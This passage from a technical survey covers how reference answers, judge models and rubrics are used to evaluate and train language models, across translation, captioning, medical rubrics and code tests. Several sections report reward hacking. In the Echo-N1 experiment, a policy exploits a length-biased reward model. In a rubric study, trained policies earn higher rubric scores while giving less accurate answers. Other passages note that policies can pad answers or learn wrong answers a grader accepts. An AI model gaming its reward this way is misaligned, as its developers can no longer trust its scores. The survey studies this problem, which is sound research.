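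The summary result is limited because it comes from one judge and one dataset, FRANK, whose articles and references come from the CNN/Daily Mail and XSum collections. Raters have judged those references to be poor, so good ones might have done less damage. Shi and colleagues found that references helped on a summarization dataset. When their 11 judges saw the article and chose the better of two summaries, a GPT-4o reference raised average accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%.

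The difference between the two tasks probably matters. A judge looking for errors in a single summary can penalize every departure from the reference. When a judge compares two summaries, both depart from the reference, so the unfair penalties partly cancel. They cancel less when one summary departs further because it is better, which is the case that matters once a policy has surpassed its references.

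Most translation and summarization tasks therefore have many acceptable outputs, so it is safer to show the judge the source and to use the reference, if at all, for specific facts or a rubric. Arithmetic problems have only one acceptable answer. Answer keys for factual questions are often incomplete, even though these questions also seem to have only one.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined 624 answers that a judge had marked right or wrong by comparing them with reference answers. The judge accepted only five wrong answers but rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the list of references was incomplete. A match with a reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

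That asymmetry does more harm as a policy improves. On a fresh set of answers, a judge of the same kind wrongly rejected about 19.8% of correct answers and wrongly accepted 2.7% of incorrect ones. If those rates stay fixed, the share of the judge's rejections that are mistaken rises steeply as the policy becomes more accurate.

| Policy's answers that are correct | Judge's rejections that are mistaken |
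|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 95% | 79% |

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose trusting a match with a reference and checking further after a mismatch. Their grader searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the answer can't influence what it finds, and turns the results into a short factual note. If the answer matches a reference, the grader accepts it unless it contains a serious error about what was asked. If it doesn't match, the grader normally judges it by the note.

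This cut the strict error from 0.198 to 0.082 but raised the lenient error from 0.027 to 0.073. The tradeoff is good for measuring a policy, since the average of the two errors fell from 0.112 to 0.077. It is less clearly good for training one, because a policy can learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer that the grader accepts.

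## Comparing outputs with a reference side by side

A similarity score measures how much an output differs from its reference, not whether the output is better or worse. A side-by-side evaluator reads the source, the output and the reference, and judges which of the two answers is better, as the human experts did for GDPval. For the shop sign, an evaluator that can read French should rate "The shop closes at six, except on Sundays" above the hurried professional's "The shop closes at six".

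In a side-by-side comparison, the reference marks the zero point of the scale instead of the top. If a win counts +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, a copy of the reference earns 0, and anything the evaluator recognises as better earns more. The limit is now the evaluator's ability to recognise better work. An evaluator that misses the omitted Sunday exception will rate the two translations as equal, and one that favours short sentences will choose the wrong translation.

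Suppose a policy truly beats its references on a share p of inputs, and the judge picks the better answer with probability a. The observed win rate is then

a · p + (1 − a)(1 − p).

With a = 0.75, the observed win rate can only range from 25% to 75%. A policy that always beats its references appears to win 75% of the time, and one that beats them 90% of the time appears to win 70%. More comparisons would distinguish the two if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge consistently prefers longer answers, a policy can raise its observed win rate by padding.

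The reference itself may contribute less than it seems. Suppose the evaluator scores the two answers separately and subtracts:

D = M(x, y) − M(x, r).

For a given source, M(x, r) is constant, so D ranks outputs in the same order as the direct score M(x, y). Subtracting it adjusts for some sources being harder than others, but doesn't correct an evaluator that overrates padding. A reference can help more when a judge model reads both answers together, because the judge may detect an omission it would have missed in one answer alone. Recording only a win or a loss also limits how high an overrated output can score.

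### Adding a signed difference to a score

ResuMe, which Noh and colleagues proposed for machine translation in 2024, keeps an ordinary reference-based metric and adds a correction that can lift an output above the reference. It works in three steps:

1. The ordinary metric scores the output against the reference.
2. A second model estimates how much better or worse the output is than the reference. This "residual" is positive if the output is better and negative if it is worse.
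3. The final score is the sum of the two.

Suppose the metric gives 1.00 to a copy of the shop sign reference and 0.85 to the complete translation. If their residuals are 0 and +0.25, the totals are 1.00 and 1.10, so the complete translation scores higher. Its residual has to exceed the 0.15 it lost for differing from the reference. A residual of +0.10 would bring it to only 0.95, still below the copy.

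Ordinary rating data can supply training examples for such a model. Any two rated translations of the same source make a pair, with one as the reference and the difference between their ratings as the target. The training data can therefore include pairs in which the "reference" is the worse translation.

Noh and colleagues reported that adding the residual improved metrics' agreement with human ratings, both on single segments and on whole systems. But Kim and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that neither reference-free metrics nor repairs such as ResuMe had consistently outperformed reference-based evaluation. Older rating data is a weak test of the correction, though, because it contains few outputs that beat their references, which are the cases the correction is meant for.

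Training can use a signed difference too. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImpRIF*, trained models to follow instructions with many constraints, some of which the model has to infer. The task score T is the share of constraints that an answer satisfies. Programs check most of them, and in multi-turn conversations a judge model checks further criteria. A stronger model also answers each instruction, and the policy earns a bonus of

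max(0, T(policy's answer) − T(stronger model's answer)).

If an instruction has ten constraints and the stronger model satisfies seven, a policy's answer that satisfies six scores 0.6. An answer that satisfies eight scores 0.8 plus a bonus of 0.1, because each constraint beyond the stronger model's seven counts double. The policy doesn't have to imitate the stronger model's answer and can score higher than it, but no bonus is available if that answer satisfies all ten constraints.

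The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, fully followed 21.4% of the instructions in the researchers' own test before fine-tuning, 42.0% after it, and 57.6% after reinforcement learning as well. The reinforcement learning also rewarded the task score and the quality of the reasoning, so these figures don't show how much the bonus contributed.

### When nearly every output wins

A win rate becomes less informative as a policy pulls away from its references. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, gives each answer a quality q and sets the probability that output y beats reference r at

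p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(q_y − q_r))).

If the output's quality rises by a small amount δ, the win rate p rises by about p(1 − p) · δ. The factor p(1 − p) is therefore the strength of the training signal. It is 0.25 when the policy wins half its comparisons and about 0.02 when it wins 98%, so the same improvement in quality raises the reward less than a twelfth as much at the higher win rate.

Some reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO, sample several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every answer beats the reference or every answer loses to it, the policy learns nothing from the comparison. The last column shows how often that would happen with eight independent answers.

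| Win rate against the reference | Signal, p(1 − p) | Chance that all eight answers get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 66% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 85% |

The table is symmetrical, so a policy learns as little from a reference that is far too good as from one that is far too weak. At a win rate of 2%, the signal is also 0.02, and all eight answers lose 85% of the time.

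Measurement suffers in the same way. Suppose one system beats the references 95% of the time and another 97%. To detect that difference with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, a team needs about

7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.03) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500

comparisons for each system, or 3,000 in all. The number 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power.

The two systems are much easier to tell apart when we compare their outputs directly. A win rate of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 97% means odds of about 32 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better system should therefore beat the other with odds of about 32 to 19, winning about 63% of comparisons. Telling that from an even split takes only about 120 comparisons at the same significance level and power.

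Both calculations assume that the comparisons are independent and have no ties. Bradley–Terry also puts all answers on a single quality scale. If one system beats the references through accuracy and the other through layout, the head-to-head result may be quite different from 63%. A team choosing between two versions of its policy should compare them directly in any case, and use the comparison with references to show how much both have improved.

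### References that get harder as the policy improves

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered both ends of this curve in *Writing-RL*, when they trained small models to write long articles. For each instruction, a judge model compared the policy's article with a reference written by another model. The policy scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Judge models tend to favour the answer they read first, so the researchers always put the policy's article second. This made winning harder and avoided the need to judge each pair in both orders. The judge agreed with people 75% of the time.

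One experiment varied only the set of references, keeping each set fixed throughout training. The policy had 7 billion parameters and was scored on WritingBench, an automatically judged writing benchmark.

| References used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the policy before this training) | 83.71 |
| The starting policy's own answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available answer to each instruction | 82.51 |

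The strongest references left the policy worse than it was before training. Lei and colleagues explain that wins were too rare early on to guide it. They also report that the weakest references stopped being useful once the policy won easily. The Bradley–Terry arithmetic predicts this, but the effect is barely visible in the final scores. The policy trained with self-generated references scored only 0.18 points below the one trained with the best set, and repeated evaluations of a single model varied by about as much.

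Their remedy is to use several reference answers of increasing quality for each instruction. The starting policy and four stronger models answer the instruction, a judge model grades the answers, and the researchers sort them from worst to best. Training begins with the lowest-graded answer as the reference. When the policy beats it, the next-best answer becomes the reference for that instruction. After a tie or a loss, the reference stays the same. The policy therefore moves quickly to better references on easy instructions, while on hard ones it keeps a reference it still has some chance of beating.

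A single win is enough to move up, and the policy never moves back down, so a judge that sometimes prefers the worse article will promote some instructions too early. The policy's average score on three writing benchmarks still rose from 82.17 to 84.49 with the ladder, compared with 83.41 when training mixed the references without a schedule and 83.83 with a fixed two-stage schedule. Mixing alone thus achieved more than half of the ladder's gain. The ladder beat the fixed schedule by 0.66 points, only a little more than the variation between runs (0.54 for the fixed schedule and 0.37 for the ladder).

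The case for side-by-side comparison is stronger. Training raised the policy's WritingBench score from 83.71 to 86.98 when the judge compared its articles with Qwen-Plus's, but only to 84.50 when the judge graded each article on its own. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate high-quality references gave 84.23. Qwen-Plus itself scored 77.62, so the policy kept improving through comparison with a model it already outscored on that benchmark. Part of that lead probably comes from the policy's earlier fine-tuning on WritingBench's own training set. In a separate check on 100 instructions, people also preferred the trained models to the best fine-tuned ones.

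Once the policy beats the highest-graded reference on the ladder, every later comparison for that instruction uses the same reference again. The reward then saturates as before, so going further requires better references.

### Exploitation arrives later

A policy can also win comparisons by exploiting the judge. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Echo-N1* while training a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot to respond with empathy. They fine-tuned WorldPM, a reward model that gives each answer a single score, on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answers were usually longer, so WorldPM learned to score longer answers higher.

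When WorldPM scored answers directly, the policy began to exploit the scoring after about 3,000 training samples. Its reward rose quickly while its answers became much longer. When WorldPM instead estimated the probability that an answer was better than a high-quality reference, the policy still exploited the scoring, but only after about 4,000 samples.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the reference kept the policy to more useful kinds of answer. The experiment can't confirm this, because it added a reference and also replaced a direct score that had no fixed upper limit with a probability that could not exceed 1. Subtracting a reference's score can't remove a preference for length, as the earlier formula for D shows. But limiting the reward reduces the gain from each further increase in length, which may explain much of the delay. Rounding the probability to a win or loss also postponed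 the exploitation, which supports this explanation.

The choice of judge seems to have mattered more than the reference. The researchers also trained a judge model that reasons in words before choosing between the answer and the reference. With that judge, the reward rose steadily and the answers did not suddenly lengthen. Yet on held-out comparisons, WorldPM had chosen the preferred answer 98% of the time on familiar material and 78% on answers from a different model. The judge model scored 93% and 69% on a stricter test that required it to choose correctly with the answers shown in both orders. The team could not have predicted from these scores that WorldPM would fail so early in training.

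A win-or-loss reward limits how much the policy can gain by fooling the judge, but it stops guiding the policy once most outputs win. A margin reward, such as ImpRIF's bonus, keeps rising with quality, but it also gives more reward to outputs that the judge overrates. The margin reward is therefore safer when programs can check the result, but if judging is a matter of taste, a win-or-loss reward is safer.

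### Replacing references that outputs have overtaken

When people can no longer write better references at a reasonable cost, a team can build them from model outputs. These are called pseudo-references. WMT's 2026 translation contest had ten language pairs without any human references, and Kanojia and colleagues built pseudo-references for these and six others. Seven models, most of them run with several prompts, produced up to 26 translations of each document. The method then chose one:

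1. It discards translations that break the document's formatting.
2. It scores the rest with MetricX-24, using only the source, and puts the scores on a common scale for that document.
3. It subtracts up to three points if a language detector finds the wrong language, depending on how confident the detector is.
4. Among near-ties, it prefers the translation with the fewest critical errors according to XCOMET, and then the one most similar to the other candidates.
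5. If the winner still has one of the worst MetricX scores for its language pair, a version edited by GPT-5.5 replaces it, provided that MetricX scores the edit at least as well.

The third step addresses the wrong-language problem described earlier. In one case, film dialogue was to be translated into Kazakh, but a fluent Russian version had the best MetricX score, at 1.65 errors against 2.58 for the best Kazakh version. The Russian version also led on the common scale, by 0.82 to 0.71. The penalty lowered its score to −2.18, so the Kazakh version won. After this step, the detector found no wrong-language documents in the whole collection.

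Only 29 of the 3,277 references came from editing. The researchers had also tried having GPT-5.5 edit every document. They told it to change as little as possible, but it rewrote more than 98% of the documents to correct a fault that affected fewer than 5%.

The pseudo-references worked about as well as human references for ranking translation systems. On segments that also had a human translation from scratch, chrF's ranking of 30 systems agreed with the human ranking at 0.83 with pseudo-references and 0.82 with human references, where 1 is perfect agreement. The test covered only one simple similarity metric and six language pairs.

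Their quality as translations varied much more. Human raters later scored them alongside the contest's entries. The translations the selector had kept from GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within about two points, on a 100-point scale, of each of the six strongest systems. Those it had kept from smaller open-weight models scored 14 to 17 points below those systems. The texts in the second group were no harder, since Gemini's own entry scored almost the same on both groups, so the fault was in the selection. MetricX had matched human judgments on only 58% of pairs in earlier contest data, and here it rated one of the smaller models, TranslateGemma, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

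References built this way inherit the errors of whatever selected them, and can also favour the models that wrote them. GPT-5.5, which wrote 23% of the pseudo-references, had the highest chrF score against them but came eighth with human raters. Kanojia and colleagues limited this problem by capping each system's share of the set at a quarter, and by recording the origin of every reference so that later users can exclude a model's work.

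In a side-by-side comparison, a poor reference is easy to beat if the judge detects its flaws, so it mainly weakens the training signal. A poor reference is more dangerous when the judge misses the same errors as the selector. If MetricX had chosen the Russian text as a reference and also judged the comparison, the correct Kazakh translation would have lost.

In the selection model, when quality and evaluator error have the same spread, the best-scoring of 100 outputs has an expected score of 3.55 but an expected quality of only 1.77. Suppose that output becomes the new reference. A later output with a true quality of 2.5, scored accurately, would be clearly better, but the evaluator would still prefer the reference, by 3.55 to 2.5. The later output would win only if the evaluator overrated it too, so each round of replacement favours outputs whose scores are more inflated by evaluator error.

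The link to human work also weakens with each round. In the first round, people wrote the reference text that the policy had to beat. After the first replacement, a model writes the reference and a metric chooses it, so people contribute mainly the ratings that trained the metric. After several replacements, those ratings may be of outputs much worse than anything the policy now writes.

People can choose the references instead. Freitag and colleagues had raters score several human versions of each sentence, then assembled new sets from the best-rated version of each. The set drawn from the two paraphrased versions received higher ratings than either set of ordinary translations. They seem to have used the same ratings to choose the versions and to score the new sets, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated, for the same reason that a selected output's score is.

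A better translation also isn't always a more useful reference. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) compared four sets of human translations, from sources ranging from ordinary agencies to translation scholars. Metric scores matched human ratings most closely when the references came from a high-quality agency, although the scholars' translations were better by human standards. Correcting a set of references improved the metrics in most cases. Lei and colleagues found something similar in side-by-side training, where the best available answers made the worst targets.

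A team that replaces its references should therefore keep the original human set as a fixed comparison and have people compare a sample of the new references with the old ones before each change. If people prefer the new references by 63% to 37%, about 120 comparisons will usually be enough to detect that preference.

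## Using a reference as a source of facts or criteria

A reference can supply a list of things to check, rather than a whole answer for a side-by-side judge to compare with the output. The evaluator checks each statement in the reference against the source, then looks for it in the output. "The shop closes at six" supplies one check, the closing time. The French source gives the same time, and both translations include it, so both pass. A similarity score would penalize the complete translation for adding the Sunday exception. This method doesn't, but it gives no credit for the addition either, because the reference doesn't mention Sundays.

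The source should generally override the reference when the two disagree, which is consistent with Gain and colleagues' argument for judging translations against the source.

| The output | The source shows that | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| omits something in the reference | the reference is right | lower |
| omits something in the reference | the reference is wrong | none |
| contradicts the reference | the reference is right | lower |
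| contradicts the reference | the output is right | none |
| adds something the reference lacks | the addition is right | none |

### Captions checked against an image

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to training a model that describes images and videos. The image is the source, and the reference is another caption of it. A separate reward model, which stays fixed during training, reads the image and both captions. It looks for facts that the trained model's caption omits or contradicts, and checks each against the image. It then scores the caption from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality. The reward is the sum of these scores, weighted by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01 respectively.

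A simplified model shows why a policy trained this way might surpass its references. Suppose an image contains N facts, such as the colour of a truck or the number of people on the pavement. The reference mentions m of them, and every set of m facts is equally likely. The policy's caption gets c facts right and k others wrong.

The caption passes the completeness check if it contains all m reference facts. The chance that it contains the first is c/N. If it does, c − 1 of the remaining N − 1 facts are also in the caption, so the chance for the second is (c − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing to the last reference fact gives

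P(all covered) = c/N · (c − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1).

In this model, the evaluator notices an error only if the reference mentions the same fact. The first error escapes with probability (N − m)/N. If it does, N − m − 1 of the remaining N − 1 facts are still safe for the second error, and so on:

P(no error caught) = (N − m)/N · (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (N − m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1).

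With N = 20 facts, the formulas give these values:

| Facts in the reference, m | All covered, c = 10 | All covered, c = 15 | All covered, c = 20 | Two errors both escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.399 | 1 | 0.716 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.129 | 1 | 0.479 |

The best possible caption is the same in every row. Once c is at least m, each further correct fact raises the first probability, which reaches 1 only when the caption contains all 20 facts. Each error lowers the second probability, which is 1 only when the caption has no errors. With a longer reference, the reward rises more steeply as correct facts are added. Going from 10 correct facts to 15 multiplies the chance of full coverage by 1.5 when m is 1 and by 3.8 when m is 3. But the reference's length doesn't change which caption scores highest, whereas under a similarity score the highest-scoring caption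 is a copy of the reference.

A reference can also be too detailed to help. If m is larger than c, the chance of full coverage is zero, and a weak caption can add several facts without any reward. The real scores from 0 to 10 avoid this by allowing partial credit.

### The random-sample assumption

On any single image, a caption that covers the reference's three facts passes the completeness check, and the other 17 facts don't raise its score. The policy has an incentive to include them only because it writes the caption without access to the reference. Any three facts could be the ones checked, so it is safest to state all 20.

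That argument only holds if references are unpredictable. The full caption scores highest as long as every fact has some chance of appearing in the reference, so the references don't have to be uniform samples. But the incentive to include a fact shrinks with that chance. If only 1% of references mention a fact, including it raises the chance of passing by at most one percentage point. If no reference mentions it, including it or getting it wrong doesn't change the chance of passing.

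Suppose that eight of the 20 facts concern the background and that references never mention them. Each reference contains three of the other 12. A caption with just those 12 facts always passes. A caption with all eight background facts and 10 of the 12 others contains 18 true facts, yet it passes with probability

(10 · 9 · 8) / (12 · 11 · 10) ≈ 0.55.

The policy would learn to leave out the background, as its references do. The references would then limit the policy again, this time by restricting what it can cover.

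Lu and colleagues' references probably don't fit the assumption well. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, generated them and was also the starting policy. Captions from one model probably share many omissions, and a policy can predict fairly well what an earlier copy of itself would mention. References from several different models and people would be closer to a random sample.

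The trained policy went beyond its references in at least one published example. For a street scene, the reference described a flowering tree, a building and three pedestrians. After training, the caption also mentioned a recessed garage and ventilation units on the wall. Lu and colleagues state that a second round added more detail without introducing errors, but the second-round caption describes three pedestrians and then a fourth walking alone, while the image shows only three.

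Such gains don't confirm the formulas, because the real reward model isn't restricted to facts in the reference. Its instructions include checking whether the caption covers everything in the image, so it could detect an omission, or reward an extra detail, without using the reference.

### What the training achieved

The researchers trained on about 29,000 images. For a second version, they used the first trained model to write new references and trained the original model again from the start. CapMAS and DecapBench are automatic benchmarks that measure how accurate and complete captions are.

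| Model | CapMAS average | DecapBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.9 | 69.2 |
| Trained with image and reference | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Trained with image only | 77.7 | 69.5 |
| Trained with reference only | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| Second version, with new references | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4 | 73.2 |

The small model passed GPT-5.4 on both averages, even though the references it learned from were no better than the captions it wrote before training. When the researchers instead trained the starting model to copy the best of eight captions it had written, its CapMAS average fell slightly, to 77.7.

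Removing the reference from the reward eliminated nearly all of the gain. The policy trained with the image alone made more accurate statements on DecapBench but covered less, which suggests that a judge without a reference often misses omissions. Removing the image reduced the gain much less, and factual accuracy on CapMAS barely changed (81.5 with the image, 81.4 without). So letting the image override the reference, which is central to the design, contributed little to that measure. One possible reason is that two captions from similar models tend to agree on what is there and differ in their mistakes, so comparing them exposes many errors even without the image.

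The results on video were more mixed. The second version led the VDC benchmark with 36.0, against 34.7 for the next model. The paper lists the starting model's score as 30.8 in one table and 33.8 in another, so the gain was either 5.2 or 2.2 points. On VCapsBench, accuracy rose from 63.3 to 72.2, below Seed 2.0 Pro's 76.5, but the rate of inconsistent statements also rose, from 11.8 to 13.7.

Human annotators ranked captions from five models on 500 images, and the trained model had the best average rank, 2.27 against 2.81 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its captions averaged 1,511 words, at least three times as long as any other model's. The annotators confirmed 494 errors in them, more than the 442 for Seed but fewer than for the other three models. They also confirmed 4,137 omissions, slightly fewer than Seed's 4,289. A judge model had found the candidate omissions by comparing the five captions with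 one another, so a very long caption adds many facts that the others can be marked as omitting. A fact missing from all five captions is never counted, so the evaluation can't detect shared omissions, which matter most to the random-sample assumption.

The VCap reward agreed with the human rankings on 61.1% of caption pairs. Lu and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but they counted ties as agreement, so random guessing would score above 50%. The reward was therefore fairly unreliable on any single pair, although training averaged it over many captions and produced good results.

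### When the judge believes the reference

Telling a judge that the image has priority doesn't guarantee that it will follow the image. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models that read both text and images tend to favour the text when the two conflict. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this on 499 images of odd scenes, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect.

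GPT-5.1 answered questions about the images with 26.3% accuracy when they had no accompanying text. Adding a false sentence lowered its accuracy to 7.9%, even though the prompt told it to prioritize the image. Accuracy rose to 84.2% when the researchers split the task into two calls. In the first, the model described the image without access to the sentence, and the second compared that description with the sentence.

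The same remedy hurt the version of Qwen3-VL-235B without extended reasoning, which scored 77.8% when it saw everything together and 68.0% with the split. The images were also deliberately adversarial, and when GPT-4o rewrote the false sentences for 100 of them, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% even without the split. Ordinary references would probably mislead it less often, but a caption model's mistakes may well resemble these false sentences, since it too can describe what is usual instead of what is there. A team that wants the source to override the reference should therefore try having its judge read the source first, and keep that order only if it helps that judge.

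### Criteria written from a reference answer

In many tasks, the input does not contain the right answer. For example, a medical question gives the patient's details but not the treatment. For such tasks, researchers turn a reference answer into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge model can mark as met or not met.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave a strong language model a question and its reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria, each clear enough to check on its own. The model labelled every criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, with the last kind describing a mistake to avoid. In one version of the method, these labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward is

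(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

In the other version, a judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall.

One of the paper's examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents and recommends starting with about 150. The rubric makes "about 150" an Essential criterion. The weights of its two Essential, three Important, one Optional and one Pitfall criteria add up to 5.3. An answer that gives a different dose for equally good reasons, and meets every other criterion, scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. The question doesn't contain the dose, so only another authority, such as a clinical guideline, could override the reference here.

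A rubric gives a score of 1 to every answer that meets all its criteria, including answers that are better than the reference in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Unlike a similarity score, which is highest for answers that match the reference, it doesn't penalize these better answers for being different. But training on the rubric score doesn't favor them over other answers that score 1.

The researchers compared rewards on HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. They trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on 3,500 of its prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

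| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge also reads the reference | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on the reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference raised the HealthBench score by 7.8 points over direct scoring, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. HealthBench may favour policies trained on rubrics because it is also graded by rubric. On a multiple-choice science test, where that advantage doesn't apply, the relative gain over direct scoring was up to 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

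*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) found that HealthBench's expert answers don't score highly on the benchmark's own physician criteria, and so treated them as examples rather than ideal answers. Imitating these answers produced a weak policy (first row), but using criteria drawn from reference answers produced a much better one (fifth row). An answer can evidently raise the right points without handling them all well.

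### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways such training goes wrong. In the first, the judge marks criteria as met when they aren't. The researchers trained policies on medical and science questions and had three leading models from different companies recheck each criterion the judge newly credited a policy with meeting.

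The share of new medical credits that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or treating an implied point as stated. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their policies and to grade the main results, so some of their reported gain may come from such mistakes.

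The other failure occurs even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when grading by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

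The make-up of the rubrics probably explains this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Using a reference answer encourages this imbalance, because it is easier to list what the answer contains than the mistakes it avoids. The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (2026), whose instructions for writing penalty criteria treat the reference as "authoritative context" and penalize failures to match its quality. The trained policy met more of the criteria about content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. VCap's 1,511-word captions may be so long for a similar reason.

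This evidence is limited because model judges without a rubric have their own biases and may undervalue specialist details that an expert would require. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance causes the decline. Adding penalties in advance may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues got 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without their Pitfall criteria, and they suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

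### Revising the criteria as the policy improves

One solution is to write criteria for mistakes after they appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid, yet both get full marks.

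Their method compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. A language model lists the differences that the rubric misses and turns the important ones into new criteria, about eight per prompt, before the policy's next update. This gave improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. The researchers also prove that

size of the error in the training step ≤ G · (total weight of the missing criteria),

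where G measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some written down and some not. Adding a correct criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. Adding a wrong one has no such guarantee.

Poor criteria can make a judge less accurate than having none. In *C2* (2026), a judge based on the model Qwen3 chose the better of two answers about 61% of the time without a rubric, 75% with good rubrics and 49%, roughly chance, with poor ones. Part of the gap between good and poor rubrics was built in, because GPT-5 had sorted them by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

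The obvious way to find new criteria is to compare an output with an expert's answer and list its faults. Tkachenko and colleagues tried this and abandoned it, because the resulting criteria turned the expert's particular choices into requirements and risked penalizing other valid answers. Their alternative looks for gaps without the expert's answer:

1. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the current rubric.
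2. A second model, which sees only the task and that answer, lists what is still missing.
3. The useful omissions become new criteria.
4. The method deletes any criterion that a weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than a stronger model's.

A similar step uses deliberately bad answers to find faults that the rubric misses. After two rounds, the correlation between the rubrics' rankings of answers and the rankings from expert-written rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.428. The answers came from eight models, some newer than the one that wrote the rubrics, so this is a modest but relevant test of whether criteria keep working on better outputs. The fourth step treats the stronger model as better in every respect, so if that model tends to ramble, the step could delete a sound criterion about brevity.

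A criterion also stops giving any signal once every output meets it, much like a reference that every output beats (*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, 2026). *RARE* (2026) measured the benefit of replacing such criteria when training a policy to write video scripts. From the same starting point, one copy of the policy continued training with the old rubric and another with a revised one. The second copy's lead grew from 0.12 points after five training steps to 0.79 after 20.

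The new criteria have to separate excellent answers from very good ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces overoptimization to failures to make this distinction, and reduces it by writing criteria from comparisons among strong, varied answers. But criteria that separate answers well can narrow what the evaluator checks. In *EvoLM* (2026), a model trained to write discriminating rubrics put 80% of the weight for one mathematics problem on a single criterion that contained the expected answer, 144. The judge could award most of the score by matching that number, so the reasoning counted for little.

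All these methods still need a way to decide whether a proposed criterion is right. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compares rubrics on pairs of synthetic answers and discourages unnecessary criteria, but a language model judges the pairs. The paper warns that this model may misjudge work it can't verify, such as complex code, and suggests running the code instead.

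## Grading code and proofs by what they do

An evaluator can run a program and check the result, which nobody can do with a translation or a summary. Even so, researchers at first graded generated code much as they graded translations, by how closely it resembled a human solution. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) lists the two usual scores as BLEU and CodeBLEU, which adapts BLEU to also account for the code's structure.

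Suppose a program must return a shop's closing hour, which is 16 on Sundays and 18 on every other day. The human solution is

`return 16 if day == "Sunday" else 18`

A wrong program replaces `==` with `!=`, so it gives the wrong hour every day of the week. A correct program looks up the exception in a small table:

`return {"Sunday": 16}.get(day, 18)`

BLEU scores the wrong program higher than the correct one because the wrong program differs from the human solution by only one symbol. CodeBLEU probably does too, because the wrong program also has almost the same structure as the human solution. Running both programs for a Sunday and a Monday shows which one works.

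*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found the same problem in real model outputs. Programs that behaved differently from the human solution often had higher BLEU scores than programs that matched its behavior. The paper argued for running tests instead, mainly because developers judge code that way, and introduced the HumanEval problem set. According to *MATCH* (2025), HumanEval has 164 problems, each with a human-written solution and an average of 7.7 human-written tests.

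The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. If each program independently has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A team benefits from the extra samples only if it has tests that can identify a working program.

Tests soon became the standard for judging similarity scores themselves. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) proposed a learned similarity metric for code and evaluated it partly by whether it agreed with test results.

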